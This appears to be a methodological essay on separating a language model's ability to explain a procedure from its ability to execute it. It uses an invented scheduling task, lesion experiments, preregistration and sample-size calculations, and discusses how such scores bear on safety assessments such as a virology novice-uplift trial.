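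Singh's market study contains an apparent crossover between two prompts. When GPT-5-mini had to commit to a framework before answering, it identified the right principle in 33.3 per cent of responses and executed correctly in 11.1 per cent. Under the separation prompt, both figures were 25.9 per cent. With 27 responses per prompt, that is 9 and 3 against 7 and 7, so the explaining half of the crossover rests on two responses. (The significant crossover that Singh reports is a different one, in which each prompt raised one model's overall score and lowered the other's.)

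### A procedure that no model has seen

Suppose a print shop has one machine and a queue of red and blue jobs. The shop follows three rules:

1. Start with the shortest job.
2. When a job finishes, add two minutes to every waiting job of the same colour.
3. After a red job, run the longest job still waiting. After a blue job, run the shortest.

| Job | Colour | Listed minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 5 |
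| B | Blue | 2 |
| C | Blue | 4 |
| D | Red | 7 |

The machine starts with B. Because B is blue, C increases to 6 minutes and the shortest waiting job, now A, runs next. Because A is red, D increases to 9 minutes and runs next, as the longest. C runs last, so the correct schedule is B (2 minutes), A (5), D (9), C (6). Anyone who forgot the extra minutes would run C second.

The evaluator can create different versions of the shop by changing four details. The first job can be the shortest or the longest, the two halves of rule 3 can stay as they are or swap, the extra minutes can go to jobs of the same colour or the other colour, and the number of extra minutes can range from one to ten. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 80 sets of rules, none of which appear in any textbook.

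The model gets several completed schedules from one shop but not the rules. If the prompt stated the rules, the model could pass the explaining test by copying them. Training the model on written rules wouldn't be a reliable alternative, because *Programming by Backprop* reports that including instructions in the training data was not enough for models to learn to execute them. Following Zheng and colleagues, the evaluator should make sure the examples are sufficient. A program can try all 80 sets of rules on a group of completed schedules and keep the group only if exactly one set fits.

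Each item consists of one group of completed schedules and one new queue. In the executing test, the model schedules the new queue. In the explaining test, held in a separate conversation, the model writes instructions for running the shop but does not see the new queue. A reader who sees only the instructions and the queue then schedules it. Both scores are the percentage of queues scheduled correctly, marked with the same answer key. The evaluator should use only queues that have no ties and whose schedule would change if any one rule changed, so that both tests need all of the rules.

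A rule that fits the examples may still be wrong. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a visual puzzle in which the solver had to extract one copy of a repeating pattern. The model o3 produced a long algorithm about trimming rows and finding the shortest repeating block, which worked on every example but was unrelated to the intended idea. In the print shop, an unusual method should earn full credit if it also works on new queues, and an evaluator can test this directly by following the method on a new queue.

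### The reader who follows the instructions

The usual alternative is to have a language model grade the instructions. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on everyday how-to instructions, has a model compare each set of steps with a correct one and look for any "critical failure" that would stop a person reaching the goal. This is sensible for recipes and repairs, since nobody can try out thousands of them. But a computer can carry out scheduling instructions in a fraction of a second, so the evaluator can test whether they work.

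A second language model could turn the instructions into a program, which then schedules the queue. If the instructions leave a choice open, the program should stop and the explanation should be marked as a failure. This rule is needed because it is easy to accidentally write a program that overlooks flaws in the instructions. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, a short program reads each line of an arithmetic procedure and calculates the correct results, but it skips any line it can't parse. That is harmless when researchers wrote the procedure, but if a model wrote it, skipping a garbled step could hide the mistake the test is meant to find.

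The translating model might also repair a bad explanation. To check for this, the evaluator gives it instructions known to be correct, along with copies that are each missing one rule. The model should produce the right schedule from nearly all of the correct instructions and almost none of the incomplete copies.

People can also serve as readers, but clever ones can likewise succeed despite poor instructions. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) asked people to predict what an algorithm would do and to describe how they thought it worked. Those with a completely correct description predicted with 97.5 per cent accuracy on average, so people who had the right idea could usually apply it. But 8 per cent of the participants reached at least 80 per cent accuracy with descriptions that matched the algorithm poorly or not at all. The evaluation should therefore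 give some readers no instructions, to measure how often they succeed without them.

### Difficulty, budgets and supplied rules

Adding jobs to the queue makes executing harder but hardly affects explaining, because a program follows correct instructions equally well with four jobs or forty. The evaluator can therefore adjust queue length until a group of reference models scores about the same on both tests. Length has a strong effect even on trivial procedures. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive and told it how to check. The instructions helped with shorter sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew.

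Both tests use the same three token budgets, say 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, and neither allows the model to run code. A model that reasons before answering may write out the rules during the executing test. If it does, damaging its ability to explain the rules should also make it worse at executing them, and that would be a real dependence between the two abilities.

In a further set of runs, the evaluator supplies the correct rules in the executing test, to separate models that never worked out the rules from models that can't apply them. *Witness* (2026) describes such a comparison on puzzle games, with a control text of the same length that contained only general advice. The rules raised Opus-5's score by 34.1 points, to 97.8, and it solved every level. They raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 1 point, to 10.1. Opus-5 had mainly been missing the rules, while Qwen3.8-27B had some other difficulty.

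### Choosing what to disable

The two interventions are lesions to separate copies of an open-weight model, one aimed at explaining and one at executing. Han and colleagues' method can find the neurons to disable. It compares two prompts with different correct answers and estimates each neuron's importance as

importance ≈ (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × gradient,

where the gradient is how fast the model's preference between the two answers changes as that neuron's activation changes. This avoids having to disable every neuron in turn.

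With the print shop, the evaluator can closely match the prompts for the two lesions. The evaluator takes completed schedules from two shops that differ only in what they do after a red job. For explaining, the model completes the sentence "After a red job, this shop runs the", with "longest" for the first shop and "shortest" for the second. For executing, the prompt gives the same schedules and says that A, a red job, has just finished while C (6 minutes) and D (9 minutes) are waiting. The next job is D in the first shop and C in the second. Both pairs of prompts depend on the same fact about the shop, which the model has to state in one pair and use in the other.

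If nearly the same neurons matter for both explaining and executing, no selective lesion of this kind is possible, which is itself a useful finding. As a rough comparison, the tasks studied by Han and colleagues shared an average of 12.9 per cent of their most important neurons with other tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent with tasks from other domains.

The controls are ten more copies of the model. In each, the evaluator disables the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those with similar activation sizes. The evaluator uses one group of shops to find the neurons to lesion and another to test the lesions.

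### Stating the predictions in advance

An evaluator who decides what counts as a dissociation after seeing the results will usually find one, because there are so many versions, budgets and scores to compare. The plan should therefore state the predictions before testing begins. If explaining and executing rely on the same parts of the model, each lesion should lower both scores. Zhang argues that models store instructions and the know-how for executing them in separate regions. If so, each lesion should mainly lower one score.

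The plan also needs to define "impaired" and "spared". For example, a score counts as impaired if it falls at least 10 points more than the average fall after random lesions. It counts as spared if the 90 per cent confidence interval for its change from the original model lies entirely within 5 points of zero.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests finalising the plan before the model to be tested exists. An evaluator can't tune the experiment to an unreleased model, and a prompt or setting that pushes one model towards the desired result often fails on another. The evaluator would develop the tests on a current model, register the plan, and run it on the next release that meets criteria written precisely enough for an outsider to apply. The plan should also specify how to clean up answers, how many items to use, and what to do if the new model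 is unsuitable, for example because it scores 99 per cent on both tests.

### An invented set of results

The scores below are invented. Each cell gives the explaining score first and the executing score second.

| Version of the model | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64 / 41 | 75 / 70 | 76 / 78 |
| Lesion aimed at explaining | 36 / 39 | 44 / 68 | 45 / 77 |
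| Lesion aimed at executing | 62 / 20 | 74 / 37 | 75 / 41 |
| Random lesions (average of ten) | 60 / 37 | 72 / 66 | 73 / 74 |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the unchanged model scores 23 points higher on explaining than on executing. This gap disappears at 16,000 tokens, so it was an artifact of the smaller budget.

At 16,000 tokens, the first lesion lowers the explaining score by 31 points and the executing score by 1, while random lesions lower explaining by 3. The second lesion lowers executing by 37 points and explaining by 1, while random lesions lower executing by 4. The results cross over at every token budget, with the first lesioned copy better at executing and the second better at explaining. The second copy's executing score rises with more tokens but has nearly levelled off at 41, so a shortage of tokens can't account for most of the drop.

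The token budgets also provide the conditions needed to show a reversed association. When the budget for the copy with the explaining lesion increases from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, its explaining score rises from 36 to 45 and its executing score rises from 39 to 77. The other lesioned copy, also at 16,000 tokens, scores higher on explaining (75) but lower on executing (41). If the two scores are plotted against each other, no curve that only rises or only falls passes through all three points.

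### What each result permits

| Result, compared with random lesions | Strongest conclusion | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One lesion lowers both scores | The disabled neurons matter for something that both tests need | The damage may be to reading the examples or working out the rules, so explaining and executing could still be separate after that point |
| One lesion lowers only one score | The neurons matter more for that test than for the other | That test may be more sensitive to this kind of damage, or need more of a shared resource |
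| Two lesions produce a crossover | No single ability that raises both scores can explain the results | One process may help one test and harm the other, or both tests may use the same parts but rely on them to different degrees |
| A crossover, with both scores rising together across budgets | Neither a single ability nor a single trade-off can explain the results | One underlying quantity may help executing up to a point and then harm it, and two quantities need not mean two mechanisms |

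The invented results belong in the last row. The explaining lesion may also have damaged the model's ability to write clear prose, so the evaluator should ask it to write the shop's rules in code and to explain something unrelated.

If neither lesion does more harm than a random one, the table doesn't apply. The lesions may just have been too small.

### How many items?

All versions of the model see the same items, so the evaluator can compare them item by item, which takes fewer items than giving each version its own set. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number needed as

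*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / (*p* − *q*)²,

*V* = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) − 2*r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

*p* and *q* are the two true success rates, and *r* is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same item. 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. In Kotawala's example, when *r* is 0.3, distinguishing 65 per cent from 60 per cent takes 1,028 items, and distinguishing 75 per cent from 65 per cent takes 229.

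A crossover requires a difference on each test. If the evaluator has an 80 per cent chance of detecting each difference and the two detections are independent, the chance of detecting both is 64 per cent. To raise each chance to 90 per cent, and the chance of detecting both to 81 per cent, the evaluator replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the sample-size calculation, which gives about 306 items.

Showing that a lesion spared a score takes more. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) treats a similar problem, how to show that compressing a model left its accuracy unchanged. The number of items depends on how often the two versions disagree, meaning that one gets an item right and the other gets it wrong. If they disagree on 20 per cent of items and the margin is 5 points, the evaluator needs

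(1.64 + 1.28)² × 0.20 / 0.05²,

or about 685 items, for an 80 per cent chance of success when there is no true difference. (The paper uses 0.84 where this has 1.28. That would give only a 60 per cent chance, because bad luck can push the estimate past the margin in either direction.)

Items from the same shop are not fully independent, since a set of rules that confuses a model once may confuse it again. Kotawala found that a well-known benchmark had too little data to separate four of nine neighbouring pairs of models, and six of nine after accounting for similarities between questions on the same subject. With *k* queues per shop and a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same shop, the number of items should be divided by 1 + 0.05(*k* − 1). Fifteen queues for each of the 80 shops make 1,200 items, equivalent to about 706 independent ones, while fourteen per shop would give slightly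 fewer than the evaluation needs.

The unchanged model and the two lesioned copies would each answer 1,200 items on each of two tests at three budgets, for 21,600 answers in all. If each of the ten random copies answers 120 items per test at each budget, that adds 7,200 answers. This is a modest amount of computing for a model small enough to lesion. Repeating the experiment on several models would take more computing, but it is the only way to know whether the result is specific to one model.

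To show that a lesion's effect is selective, an evaluation has to test the difference between the falls in the two scores. A common mistake is to infer selectivity because one fall is statistically significant and the other isn't. Suppose a lesion lowers explaining by 10 points and executing by 6, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first fall is significant, but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of about 5.7 (if the errors are independent), which is no evidence of selectivity. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many small studies seem to find interactions.

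Testing the difference directly can take a very large sample. According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), an interaction in a balanced experiment has twice the standard error of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it equally well takes 4² = 16 times as much data. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that an effect that reverses is much easier to detect than one that only shrinks. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore look for lesions with opposite effects rather than try to measure a slight difference between two drops in performance.

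### A biology test and a laboratory trial

Safety assessments often have to combine evidence about what a model can explain with evidence about what happens when somebody acts on its explanations. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks about laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. It is hard even for specialists, who score 21.1 per cent on the 107 of its 279 questions that don't need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Leading models had overtaken experts on tests of this kind by the time the trial described next was published.

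*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that modelled the steps of a virology workflow. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and leading models from three companies. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

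Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core series of tasks. The model group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when all participants were counted.

The participants did the laboratory work in the trial, so the two results together don't show that the models can explain virology but not execute it. The gap lies somewhere between a model's knowledge and a beginner's laboratory work, and can't be a dissociation within the model. The trial is more like the explaining test in the print shop, where a reader tries to follow the model's instructions. But in the print shop, the evaluator first checks that readers succeed with correct instructions. Hong's team had no group working from instructions known to be correct, so a failure could be due to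 the advice, how the participant asked for it, or unsteady technique.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), separates some of these. It examines the model group's conversations and notebooks for one of the five tasks, in which participants had to plan which materials to combine and how before doing the hands-on work.

| Stage reached in the model group | People |
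|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

A good part of the apparent failure to execute came from planning. The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 41 per cent succeeded. Those 29 may have been more capable in general, so the others might not have done as well with a correct plan. The models had often given wrong advice about planning. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

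The trial is also weak evidence that the models of 2025 gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The benefit was much clearer on written biology tests, which involve no hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17.

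### What a safety assessor can infer from each score

A low executing score shows only that the model failed with the tools, instructions and effort it had. In the invented results, an assessor who tested the unchanged model with 1,000 tokens would have recorded 41 per cent, about half its score with 16,000. To argue that a dangerous ability is absent, the assessor has to give the model good tools and prompts, allow repeated attempts, raise the budget until the score stops rising, and preferably train the model on similar harmless tasks.

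A larger budget won't always help. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which has models run simulated laboratory experiments, only 8 of Claude Opus 5.5's 21 failed runs used at least 90 per cent of the budget. Most of the other 13 probably failed for reasons other than a lack of budget. An assessor who checks how much of the budget the failed runs used has a better argument than one who reports only the failures, although a better prompt or tool might still have rescued some of the runs.

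A high explaining score doesn't show that a model can act on what it explains. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares two versions of the same 100 cases. When models received all the evidence and a proposed action, they judged the action correctly 95 to 99 per cent of the time. When they had to gather the evidence and take the action themselves, they succeeded 28 to 52 per cent of the time. Every proposed action in the first test was valid, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100 per cent. But even a much stricter test of judgement would not have tested whether models could find the evidence or carry out the action.

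A poor explanation also doesn't show that a model can't do the task. In TwinLab-Bench, models wrote a plan before each run. During the run, they earned 87 per cent of the available marks on decisions that the plan stated in full, but still earned 62 per cent on decisions that it didn't mention. An assessor who read only the plans would have missed much of what the models later did correctly.

Which score matters more depends on who would carry out the dangerous procedure. If the worry is that a model will advise a person, the assessor needs to know how well people of the relevant skill do with its explanations, and the model's own failure to execute the procedure is little reassurance. If the worry is that a model will act by itself, using software or laboratory equipment, the executing score matters more, and training the model not to explain the procedure may not lower it. At 16,000 tokens,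 the two lesioned copies in the invented results average 61 and 58 over both tests. An assessor who used these averages would rate the copies about equally dangerous, even though the first executes well but explains poorly and the second does the reverse.
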